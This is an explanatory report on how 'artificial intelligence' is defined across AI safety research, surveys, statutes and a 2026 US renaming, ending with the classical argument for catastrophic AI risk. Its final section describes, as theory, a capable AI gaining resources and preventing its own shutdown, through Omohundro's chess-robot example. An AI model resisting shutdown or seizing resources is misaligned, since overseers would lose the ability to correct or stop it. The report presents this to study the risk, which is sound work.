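# What "artificial intelligence" means in AI safety, and whether the field's subject has changed

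## The question and the terms it depends on

AI safety is the research and policy field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People dispute its exact borders, and those who work in it have used "AI" to mean different things: a hypothetical mind that matches or exceeds humans, any system that pursues goals well, or a trained network that finds patterns in data. Which meaning they have in mind affects what they worry about. Someone thinking of the hypothetical mind asks how anyone could keep control of it, while someone thinking of the trained network may ask why it turned down a loan application, or how it will behave on data unlike what it was trained on.

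One could describe the recent history of AI safety as a shift in subject from human-level general systems to fast, opaque pattern-learners. Whether that description is accurate depends on what the terms mean and on the field's history.

### Who works on AI safety, and on what

The work is done in universities, in AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, in non-profits such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and in government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Much of it is published outside the usual academic channels. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares AI safety with AI ethics, and its ethics papers come from two conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so its safety papers come from an older collection of published work and from preprints by 35 labs and individual researchers,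 for a total of 1,780.

The two sets of papers differ in vocabulary. Only the safety papers discuss catastrophic risks and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers that someone plants in a model), while the ethics papers focus mainly on fairness and algorithmic bias. Both sets raise concerns about weak governance and systems whose workings nobody can explain.

The older collection came from *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review by the same two researchers (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) that sorted 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when their data is mislabelled or corrupted. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", which includes what happens when a system can modify its own code. The researchers concluded that the field is much wider than existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction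 or something comparably bad.

That conclusion is probably right, but the ranking is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because which problems appear central to AI safety depends heavily on where one looks. Their search counted "robust" as a safety word, which pulls in a lot of ordinary machine-learning research on noisy data. They kept only papers that stated a need for safe AI, which helps, but they left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Their search also stopped in November 2023.

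### Written rules and learned numbers

There are two ways to make a spam filter, and the difference between them matters throughout this report. In the first, a programmer reads junk mail, notices what the messages have in common and writes a rule for each feature. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months doing this in the early 2000s, as he describes in *A Plan for Spam*. The method works surprisingly well at first. A single rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of his legitimate mail.

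Then he tried statistics. In a simplified version of his method, a person first sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, and the program counts how often each word appears in each group. In Graham's figures, "click" appears in 797 of every 1,000 spam messages and 12 of every 1,000 legitimate ones, so it is about 66 times as common in spam. If half of all incoming mail is spam, the probability that a message containing "click" is spam is 797 / (797 + 12), or about 98.5%.

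Other words then shift the estimate. Suppose "agenda" is twenty times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. If we treat the words as independent evidence, a message with both "click" and "agenda" has odds of 66 to 20, or roughly 3 to 1, of being spam, and a cautious filter would let it through. Graham's statistical filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and lost no legitimate mail, while the "click" rule alone missed about 200. This comparison exaggerates what learning adds, because it sets a whole filter against one rule, on one man's mail. Still, Graham had spent six months working on rules before he switched to the statistical filter.

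The number 66 in the filter came from the examples, and a different person's mail would have produced a different number. A learned system is a program of this sort. Its behaviour comes from numbers, called parameters, rather than from rules written by hand, and training is the process that sets those numbers from data. People still write the code that does the counting and combining, but they no longer write the description of spam.

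A neural network is a learned system made of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit adds up its inputs and passes a result on to the next layer. Every connection has a weight, a parameter that fixes how strongly one unit affects another, and training makes many small corrections to the weights to reduce the network's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, gives the example of an image network in which early layers may come to detect edges and later layers combine these into faces or objects. Programmers don't specify those features, and the weights don't come with labels, whereas each number in the spam filter belongs to a word that anyone can look up.

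A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word. Further training turns it into a system that answers questions or writes code. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Developers now commonly build agents by connecting a language model to tools, such as a web browser and a memory, and running it in a loop.

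Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Writers differ over whose intentions should count. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) leaves open whether the standard is one person, an institution or humanity. The choice matters because a system that perfectly follows one user's wishes may help that user hurt someone else.

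### How neural networks inherited the name

On 31 August 1955 four researchers proposed that ten people spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire studying "artificial intelligence". *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) based the plan on the conjecture that people can in principle describe any feature of intelligence, including learning, exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. The researchers wanted machines to use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only humans could then solve, and they thought one summer might bring a significant advance on at least one of these. From the beginning, then, they measured machines against human abilities but left the method open.

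Two traditions competed over how to build an intelligent machine. The symbolic tradition held that thinking is manipulating symbols according to rules, so building such a machine meant working out the rules and programming them. The neural-network tradition, which historians often call connectionism, started with simple connected units and let their connections adjust to experience.

Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons Spike Back*, a history of this rivalry, argue that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky coined the name to oppose the connectionist side. The proposal only partly fits this account. "Neuron Nets" is the third of its seven topics, Minsky's biographical note mentions a machine he had built to simulate learning by nerve nets, and Nathaniel Rochester, another of the four, was also simulating nerve nets. In a 1988 review that Cardon and colleagues quote, McCarthy said he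 wanted to get away from cybernetics, the study of feedback and self-correction in machines and animals, and from its leading figure, Norbert Wiener. It seems more likely that the name began as a break with cybernetics and that the symbolic researchers made it their own over the following decade.

In the late 1950s the neural side still had the more famous machine. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, built the Perceptron to recognise images. The hardware version had 400 light sensors and stored its weights in adjustable resistors, which electric motors turned during learning.

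In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what such machines could not do. Their best-known example is "exclusive or", where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network with a single layer of weights cannot compute this. If either input alone is enough to push the sum over the threshold, both together also push it over, and the output comes on when it should stay off. Adding a layer removes the limit, but a method for training several layers caught on only in 1986. Funding also went to other approaches. From 1964 to 1974, a small circle of researchers working on symbolic AI at three universities received 75% of what the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency spent on AI.

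The symbolic tradition succeeded commercially in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, the model for many of them, used 600 if-then rules to diagnose infectious blood diseases. Such rules are easy to read and to revise one at a time, but perception and ordinary language seemed to need endless numbers of them. Performance stayed limited, and the market collapsed before the end of the decade.

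Neural networks then had lean years too, roughly from 1995 to 2007. Their breakthrough came in 2012, in an annual contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. A vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed recalled that the leading conventional entries all had error rates of about 27%. A network from Geoffrey Hinton's group had an error rate of 17%. By the same account, someone asked Yann LeCun, who had also long worked on neural networks, whether these networks differed from the ones he had designed in the 1980s, and he said they did not. The data and computing power had grown enormously since the 1980s. Within a few years, neural networks also overtook conventional methods in speech recognition and machine translation.

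Cardon and colleagues describe the change as a reversal of the machine's inputs and outputs. Programmers used to put in rules and get answers. Now they put in data together with the desired answers and get what is, in effect, the program. The researchers who successfully argued for this approach knowingly gave up being able to follow the calculation in exchange for better predictions. People still design the networks, choosing mostly by trial and error how many layers to use, how the layers connect and what counts as an error.

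The computer scientist Michael Jordan has remarked that Wiener's programme eventually prevailed, but under McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence". The same name came to refer to different technology.

### A claim with several parts

Cardon and colleagues end their history by complaining that popular images of AI are obsolete and still come from the symbolic era and the science fiction it inspired. Applied to AI safety, the argument is that the field used to focus on human-level general systems and now deals with fast, opaque systems that learn patterns.

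That sentence describes the old systems as written and general, and the new ones as learned, narrow, fast and opaque (people have difficulty explaining why they produced a given output). It also implies that nobody is aiming at human level any more. These properties do not always occur together, so bundling them can mislead. A few of the systems already described are counterexamples, as is Cyc, an unfinished attempt to write down common-sense knowledge by hand as a vast set of logical statements.

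| System | Where its behaviour comes from | Range | Can a person trace an output to its reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Hand-written rules | Blood infections | Yes, rule by rule |
| Cyc | Hand-written statements | Common sense in general (the aim) | In principle |
| Statistical spam filter | Counts from sorted mail | Spam | Yes, word by word |
| 2012 image network | Weights trained on labelled photographs | 1,000 kinds of picture | Only with great difficulty |
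| Large language model | Weights trained on text | Very wide | Only with great difficulty |

The spam filter is learned and narrow, but anyone can check why it blocked a message. Cyc aimed at generality without relying on learning. Language models fit the claim poorly because they are learned and opaque but not narrow. In 2023, Burden and colleagues still described most learned systems as narrow and treated language models as the notable exception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is about "general-purpose AI" throughout, and language models are its first example.

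Speed is also hard to define. Many recent language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computing and tends to give better results on hard problems. The speed of such a system therefore depends partly on how long its operator is willing to wait.

Aiming at human level is a different kind of property, because it belongs to the people who build a system. The same image classifier could be a finished product for one company and a step towards a general mind for another, and nobody could tell which by inspecting its weights.

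The 2012 contest changed what engineers build, but that does not show that safety researchers changed what they study. The dates give some reason to doubt that they did, because *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about minds far more intelligent than humans, came out in 2014, two years after neural networks won the contest.

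## Definitions by likeness to humans, by function and by law

Judging whether AI safety has changed its subject requires knowing what the subject was, and common definitions of AI cover quite different machines. Some definitions compare the machine with a human being, while others consider only what it does. Lawmakers, who need a definition that regulators can apply to actual products, have mostly chosen the functional kind, which has difficulty excluding simple devices such as thermostats.

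### Thinking or acting, like a human or ideally

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is the field's standard textbook, looked at how eight other textbooks from 1978 to 1993 defined AI. They sorted the definitions into four types, based on whether a definition concerns how a machine thinks or how it behaves, and whether the standard is a human being or some ideal of correctness.

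If AI means human-like thinking, a program that diagnoses illness should work through a case as a doctor would, shortcuts included. If AI means human-like behaviour, the program only has to reach the diagnoses that doctors reach, by whatever method. If AI means ideal thinking, the program should draw the conclusions that logic or probability theory supports, even where most doctors would draw others. If AI means ideal behaviour, the program should do whatever best serves the stated goal, such as the patient's survival.

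Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, found a real definition of each type:

- **Human behaviour:** the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, defined AI as the science of "making computers do things that require intelligence when done by humans".
- **Human thought:** Deutsche Telekom, the phone company, defined it as the "imitation of human intelligence processes by machines".
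- **Ideal behaviour:** the European Commission wrote of systems that analyse their environment and act, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals.
- **Ideal thought:** Google called AI "computer programming that learns and adapts".

Google's definition fits loosely, because a program can learn and adapt without reasoning correctly. A spam filter does this when it learns a coincidental pattern from one person's mail.

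There is some older evidence that researchers lean towards the ideal types. In 2003 Latanya Sweeney classified 996 works that Russell and Norvig cite in their textbook and put 987 of them under ideal thinking or ideal behaviour. But Russell and Norvig favour the ideal-behaviour approach, so their bibliography isn't a neutral sample.

### What researchers and policymakers meant in 2019

Krafft and colleagues wanted to know whether the people who write AI policy mean the same thing by "AI" as the people who build it. They ran two surveys of AI researchers in May and July 2019, with 98 people in one and 86 in the other. They also read 40 English-language policy documents that governments, companies and non-profits published between 2017 and 2019.

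In the second survey, the researchers saw four sample definitions, one of each type, and 65% preferred one of the two ideal types. When asked directly which kind of characteristic matters most, 66% chose an ideal type. The first survey had invited people to write their own definition. Only 18 did, and 72% of those definitions were of an ideal type. The two coders who sorted them initially agreed on just 56%, so the types are hard to tell apart in practice. The second survey is better evidence because the researchers picked the type themselves.

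Of the 40 policy documents, 15 made recommendations about AI without defining it. Among the definitions in the rest, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour. With about 25 documents left, that majority would have disappeared if two or three definitions had been classified differently.

To check their own judgement, Krafft and colleagues also counted how many definitions contained the word "human". It appeared in 28% of the researchers' definitions and 62% of the policy documents'. The count agreed with their judgement, but it is a crude test. It would have classed the definition they go on to recommend as a comparison with humans, because that definition refers to "human-defined objectives".

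The first survey also asked whether particular devices rely on AI, without giving a definition. These are the shares of researchers who agreed at least somewhat:

| Device | Researchers who called it AI |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Automated licence-plate reader | 80% |
| Software that compares police booking photos | 74% |
| Roomba robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
| Infrared camera | 11% |
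| Binoculars | 0% |

The Roomba was the only example that really divided the researchers, so researchers can disagree about the definition of AI and still mostly agree about which systems count as AI. By contrast, earlier research in Seattle by some of the same team found that city employees did not regard licence-plate readers or photo-comparison software as AI.

These results come from volunteers on mailing lists and predate ChatGPT by more than three years. The main results held up in a second pair of samples, which Krafft and colleagues recruited through social media and their own contacts, but the percentages are not a reliable description of researchers today.

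### Do human-like definitions draw attention to the future?

Krafft and colleagues warned, based on the gap between the two groups, that policymakers who define AI by comparing it with people may worry about the future and neglect systems already in use. They argued that such definitions best fit hypothetical future systems. As evidence on risks, they reported that 83% of researchers in the first survey agreed that oppression and discrimination are relevant to AI, and 82% agreed that economic inequality is, while only 42% agreed that existential threats to humanity are.

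The study doesn't test this inference, though it is plausible. Only the researchers answered questions about risk. Supporting the claim about policymakers would require checking whether, among the 40 documents, those with human-like definitions spend more space on future systems. One of the study's own examples goes against the pattern. *Algorithms in decision-making*, a 2018 report by a committee of Britain's House of Commons, defines AI as software that simulates "elements of human behaviour such as learning, reasoning and classification", but the report is about software that organisations were already using to make decisions about people.

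The 42% figure also complicates the argument. Most of these researchers seem to have preferred ideal-type definitions, but a large minority still thought existential threats relevant. People can worry about a powerful future system without expecting it to resemble a person, because a machine that is very good at achieving the wrong goal would be reason enough to worry.

The Seattle finding suggests a more convincing reason that definitions matter. If city staff don't think of a licence-plate reader as AI, they may never apply a rule about "AI" to it. The harm then comes from what the definition leaves out, even if concern about the distant future distracts no one.

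The argument is also out of date. In 2019 it was reasonable to treat a machine that behaves like a person across many tasks as hypothetical. People now hold long conversations with chatbots and give them work they used to give to colleagues, so a definition by human-like behaviour covers some of the most widely used products.

### Does "AI" keep changing what it refers to?

Once a program does a job reliably, people see it as ordinary software and reserve the term "AI" for whatever is still hard, a pattern now known as the AI effect. John McCarthy, who helped choose the field's name in 1955, said, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Donald Michie, an early AI researcher in Britain, had a similar complaint in 1971, when he wrote that "AI" was just a label for whatever people could not yet get computers to do well.

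If the effect were universal, AI could never succeed as a subject. The survey by Krafft and colleagues suggests that the effect depends on who is speaking. Licence-plate readers rely on optical character recognition, an old technique that works well, yet four in five researchers still called them AI, while the city staff did not. People who meet a technology only as a finished tool may be the quickest to stop calling it AI, but two small studies are not enough to establish that.

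In a blog post from early 2023 for readers without a technical background, Woodside argued that "AI" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on the context in which someone uses it. "Today", for example, always means the day of speaking, so the date it refers to changes. In Woodside's account, "AI" means roughly "whatever methods currently produce outputs most like those of human thinking". In the 1980s those methods were logic programs. Later they were statistical learning from small, carefully prepared datasets, and since about 2012 they have been large neural networks. Woodside regards these as separate fields that share a name but require different skills. A researcher who had spent years on the statistics of language found that much of that expertise no longer applied and, in a sense, was no longer an AI researcher.

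This explains a lot about headlines and job adverts, but it works less well as a claim about what the word strictly means. Nobody can truthfully call last Tuesday "today", but people still call Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, an AI system. Woodside does too, under the label "good old-fashioned AI". In research usage, the word seems to have taken in new methods without giving up the old ones, while its most typical example has changed, probably from an expert system in 1985 to a chatbot now.

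### What the law counts as AI

A statute has to define AI explicitly because someone must decide whether a given product falls under it. Krafft and colleagues proposed that a definition for policy should cover both current and future systems, make sense to non-experts and allow for reporting and oversight. They thought the definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, met these conditions. The 2019 version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for a set of human-defined objectives.

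The US Congress adopted this wording almost unchanged in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021. The definition is now in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. Its second sentence adds that AI systems perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to work out options for information or action.

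In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system. It allowed objectives to be "explicit or implicit", which suits language models, because training shapes their aims and nobody writes them down line by line. It also added "content" to the list of outputs and required that the system infer from its input how to produce those outputs. Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, follows the revised text closely. It covers machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and "may" adapt after deployment, so a system that never changes after deployment can still count.

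Whether a system meets the European definition depends almost entirely on whether it "infers". Lawmakers wrote in the Act's preamble that the definition should not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The European Commission tried to clarify the boundary in February 2025 with guidelines that do not bind the courts. The guidelines include systems that learn from data, such as a spam detector trained on labelled emails. They also include systems that reason from encoded expert knowledge, such as early medical expert systems, so MYCIN would qualify despite its hand-written rules. They exclude basic data processing, simple statistical forecasts and "classical heuristics", such as a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions by a fixed formula.

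Logistic regression is a harder case. A bank might use this standard statistical method to estimate the probability that a borrower will default. The program multiplies each fact about the borrower by a weight learned from past loans, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The Commission lists logistic regression among long-established optimisation methods that fall outside the definition. Yet Paul Graham's spam filter does almost the same arithmetic. It multiplies the odds that each word contributes, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so it also converts a weighted sum into a probability. Under the guidelines, the spam detector counts as AI, but a very similar calculation appears not to. The Act also lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI, which would have little effect if the usual method for it were exempt.

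Four systems put through all of these definitions come out like this. The judgements are approximate.

| Definition | Thermostat | Logistic regression for loans | Chess program with fixed rules | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does what takes intelligence in humans (Turing Institute) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Imitates human thought (Deutsche Telekom) | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Acts with some autonomy towards goals (European Commission, before the Act) | Barely | Only if it makes the decision | Yes | Yes |
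| Learns and adapts (Google) | No | Learns in training | No | Learns in training |
| US Code, section 9401(3) | First sentence yes, second doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act with guidelines | No | Unclear | No | Yes |

A thermostat is an AI system under the first sentence of the American definition, because it has an objective that a human sets, such as 20°C, and makes decisions that influence a real environment. The second sentence probably excludes it, because it requires a system to build a model, and comparing a temperature with a number is hardly that. European lawmakers excluded thermostats by requiring inference, but this also excluded the sort of program that many people in the 1990s would have named first as an example of AI.

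### Why laws count computing power

These definitions separate AI from other software, but they put a loan calculator and a chatbot in the same category. Lawmakers could accept this as long as they could regulate AI by its use. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, took this approach and set strict duties for systems used in areas such as hiring or credit. But a large language model has no single intended use. The same model can draft a letter or help someone break into a computer network, and its developer may not know how each customer will use it. Lawmakers therefore added a category for the models themselves.

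The EU calls them "general-purpose AI models": models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Since a regulator can't easily measure generality, the Commission uses training compute as a guide. This is the total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations, that go into training a model. Three thresholds matter most:

- **10²³ operations (EU):** above this, the Commission's guidelines of 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it can produce text or speech, or make images or video from text.
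- **10²⁵ operations (EU):** above this, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.
- **10²⁶ operations (California):** above this, a model is a "frontier model" under a state law in force since January 2026. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

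According to figures that Woodside collected, a simple learned program from 2001 took about 6 × 10¹³ operations to train, the image network that won the 2012 contest took 4.7 × 10¹⁷, and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI developed in 2020, took more than 2 × 10²³. The threshold for systemic risk is therefore about 21 million times the figure for the 2012 network, but at most 50 times the figure for GPT-3. In Europe, GPT-3 would count as a general-purpose model but not as one with systemic risk.

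Compute is a practical measure because a company can estimate it before training begins, and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, which training compute measures only indirectly. Engineers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. Many recent models also gain much of their ability from extra computation while they are answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. EU law partly accounts for these problems by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold, and letting a developer argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk.

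"Frontier" is a better example of an indexical than "AI", because it means the most advanced models at the time of speaking, which included GPT-3 in 2020. California's lawmakers defined it by a fixed number, which makes the law usable but means the number will go out of date. They seem to have expected this, since the state's technology department has to assess the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

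### "Super Intelligence" in US federal usage

In 2026 the US government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" without changing its meaning. Donald Trump had complained about the name since at least July 2025, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would now use "super" in place of "artificial". A week later he signed an executive order under which federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits, and "will not acknowledge" the old term.

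One reason given in the order is that current technology far exceeds what people imagined when they adopted the old name. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House also objects that "artificial intelligence" implies tools that merely copy human thinking. That fairly describes some definitions, such as Deutsche Telekom's, but the definition in federal law doesn't compare machines with humans. The new name invites the comparison more strongly, because researchers use "superintelligence" for an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field.

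The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever section 9401(3) already covers, so the term, as the order uses it, includes even spam filters. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, confirms that the order changes the terminology, not the range of technologies that federal law covers. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording.

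This might be temporary. Trump gave the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose legislation with a new definition. Inside the Suits calculated the deadline as 28 November in *The government stops saying AI* (2026). A week later, there was no public sign of a proposal. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), published on 6 December, still gives the statutory wording and mentions no replacement. Kratsios only has to send the draft to the President, so there may be a draft that nobody outside the government has seen.

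Agencies have mostly complied, though unevenly. Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on the government's site AI.gov on 2 October. By 29 October the site had become SI.gov and no longer used "AI" at all. The renamed site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, also applies the new term retroactively to orders that Trump signed in 2025. Other departments use both terms. Giella reports that when the Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", six of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

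On 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to stick with "artificial intelligence", whatever name federal agencies use. A company in California may therefore call the same model AI when dealing with a state regulator and SI when dealing with a federal one. Lawyers at Wiley expect the federal term to cause similar problems with state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance programmes.

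Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, objected on other grounds. In early December he predicted that Congress would not adopt "SI" as a name for AI, except for a frontier language model that has reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or come close to it. The order instead applies the term to everything that federal law already calls AI, and neither the order nor the statute contains a test for when a model meets Lieu's standard.

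## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

The law has no test for Lieu's "high bar", but since the 2000s researchers have had a scale on which, in theory, one could set it. Several early writers on AI safety defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. One can then in principle compare a machine with a person without asking whether the machine thinks like a person, so the definition belongs to the ideal-behaviour type in Russell and Norvig's scheme. A "goal" here is an outcome that a system's choices tend to bring about, whether or not the system has wishes or feelings.

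### A score across all environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turned this idea into a formula. The paper surveyed definitions from psychology and AI research and condensed them into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

They then described any test as an exchange between an agent and an environment. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins $1 for a correct guess. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will change its guess after enough rounds. Rewards make it possible to test an agent that doesn't understand language, much as a trainer teaches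 a dog with treats.

The formula adds up the agent's results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
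- V(π, μ) is the agent's expected score in that environment, meaning the total reward it would collect on average.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

They could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many, so they gave simpler ones more weight. This follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. The expected answer to "2, 4, 6, 8, ?" is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those numbers and gives 58.

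A toy case with only three environments shows how the weights work:

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.525 |

The generalist scores slightly higher, even though the specialist is perfect at A. If the specialist were perfect only at C, it would score only 0.125. Deep Blue is in roughly that position. It plays chess superbly but does nothing else, and chess has a small weight because describing it takes a fairly long program. Legg and Hutter conclude that a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would outscore Deep Blue.

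Nobody can calculate the exact total. Finding K means showing that no shorter program describes the environment, which would require knowing what every shorter program eventually does. Some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. There are also infinitely many environments to test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore treated a practical test as an approximation. One approach, which the 2007 paper had already suggested, is to test the agent on a sample of randomly generated environments.

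The definition can be sound even though the score is impossible to compute. Mathematicians similarly define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, although no one can check a sequence for every pattern. The weighting of environments is more questionable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The environments that matter most to people, such as a hospital or a financial market, may not have short descriptions, and if they don't, they would barely affect the score.

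### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a different measure in a blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It is based on how hard it would be to do as well as the system by chance. Yudkowsky ranks all the possible outcomes by how well they serve the system's goal, then divides the number that are at least as good as the one it achieved by the total number. The optimisation power, in bits, is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach that fraction.

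Suppose a delivery company has 1,024 possible routes and its software picks the shortest. A random choice would do as well 1 time in 1,024. Since 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, the software has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. If it had picked the fourth-shortest route, a random choice would do at least as well 4 times in 1,024, which corresponds to 8 bits. An outcome that a random choice would match or beat only once in a million times corresponds to about 20 bits.

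The measure doesn't account for effort. A program that checks all 1,024 routes gets the same 10 bits as one that goes straight to the best. One reader pointed out that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky didn't equate intelligence with a number of bits. He defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires getting results without wasted effort and across many domains.

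Legg and Hutter disagree that intelligence should depend on how efficiently an agent computes. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. Their formula therefore ignores how much computation an agent uses, though it does give higher scores to agents that learn from fewer observations.

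### The argument that capable machines could be dangerous

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, used this conception of intelligence to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The classical argument has four premises:

1. Machines can become much better than humans at achieving goals.
2. A machine's ability to achieve goals does not settle which goals it has.
3. Most goals give a capable machine reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
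4. The goals that people actually want a machine to have are hard to state correctly.

If all four are true, people could build a machine that is far more capable than they are and has a slightly different goal from the one they intended. It would have reasons to compete with them for resources they need, and it would probably win.

In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that people underestimate how far intelligence could exceed the human level because they compare humans only with each other. On a scale that starts with an amoeba, the range "from village idiot to Einstein" is a small dot. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) adds that humans are merely the first species able to build a technological civilisation, so there is little reason to think they are near the upper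 limit of intelligence.

They also thought progress beyond human level might be sudden. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good had suggested that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that progress might instead slow, because the easiest improvements come first and later ones may be much harder. But the argument doesn't depend on a sudden rise. A gradual one would give people more time to notice mistakes, but not necessarily the ability to correct them.

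**The independence of goals and intelligence.** In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named this premise the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on a beach and calculating the digits of pi forever.

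The usual objection is that a truly intelligent machine would see that such a goal is pointless. Bostrom avoids much of this dispute by using "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This may be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, even if moral truths exist and motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could plan brilliantly without whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

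The thesis has exceptions. A very simple system can't hold a very complicated goal, and as *General purpose intelligence* notes, an agent that wants to be an idiot won't stay clever for long. The thesis also covers only which designs are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains that these include machines that make paperclips and machines that are nice. The thesis rules out both the idea that any sufficiently intelligent machine will be good and the idea that none can be, but it doesn't show which kind people are likely to build. Even the economist Bryan Caplan, a critic, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" when Yudkowsky challenged him to say which premises he denied, though he found the more technical wording hard to judge (Caplan 2016).

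Given how Bostrom defines intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is close to true by definition. The same holds in Legg and Hutter's framework, where the environment supplies the reward, so a single agent could pursue chess victories in one environment and paperclips in another. Neither definition settles whether the methods people use to make machines capable also tend to give them certain goals.

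**Reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.** Omohundro set out this premise in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference talk he gave in March 2008, illustrates it with a chess-playing robot. Suppose the robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible. It expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, but only 10 if someone turns it off tonight. If it is capable enough to understand this and prevent the shutdown, it has a reason to do so, even though nobody gave it a goal of staying on.

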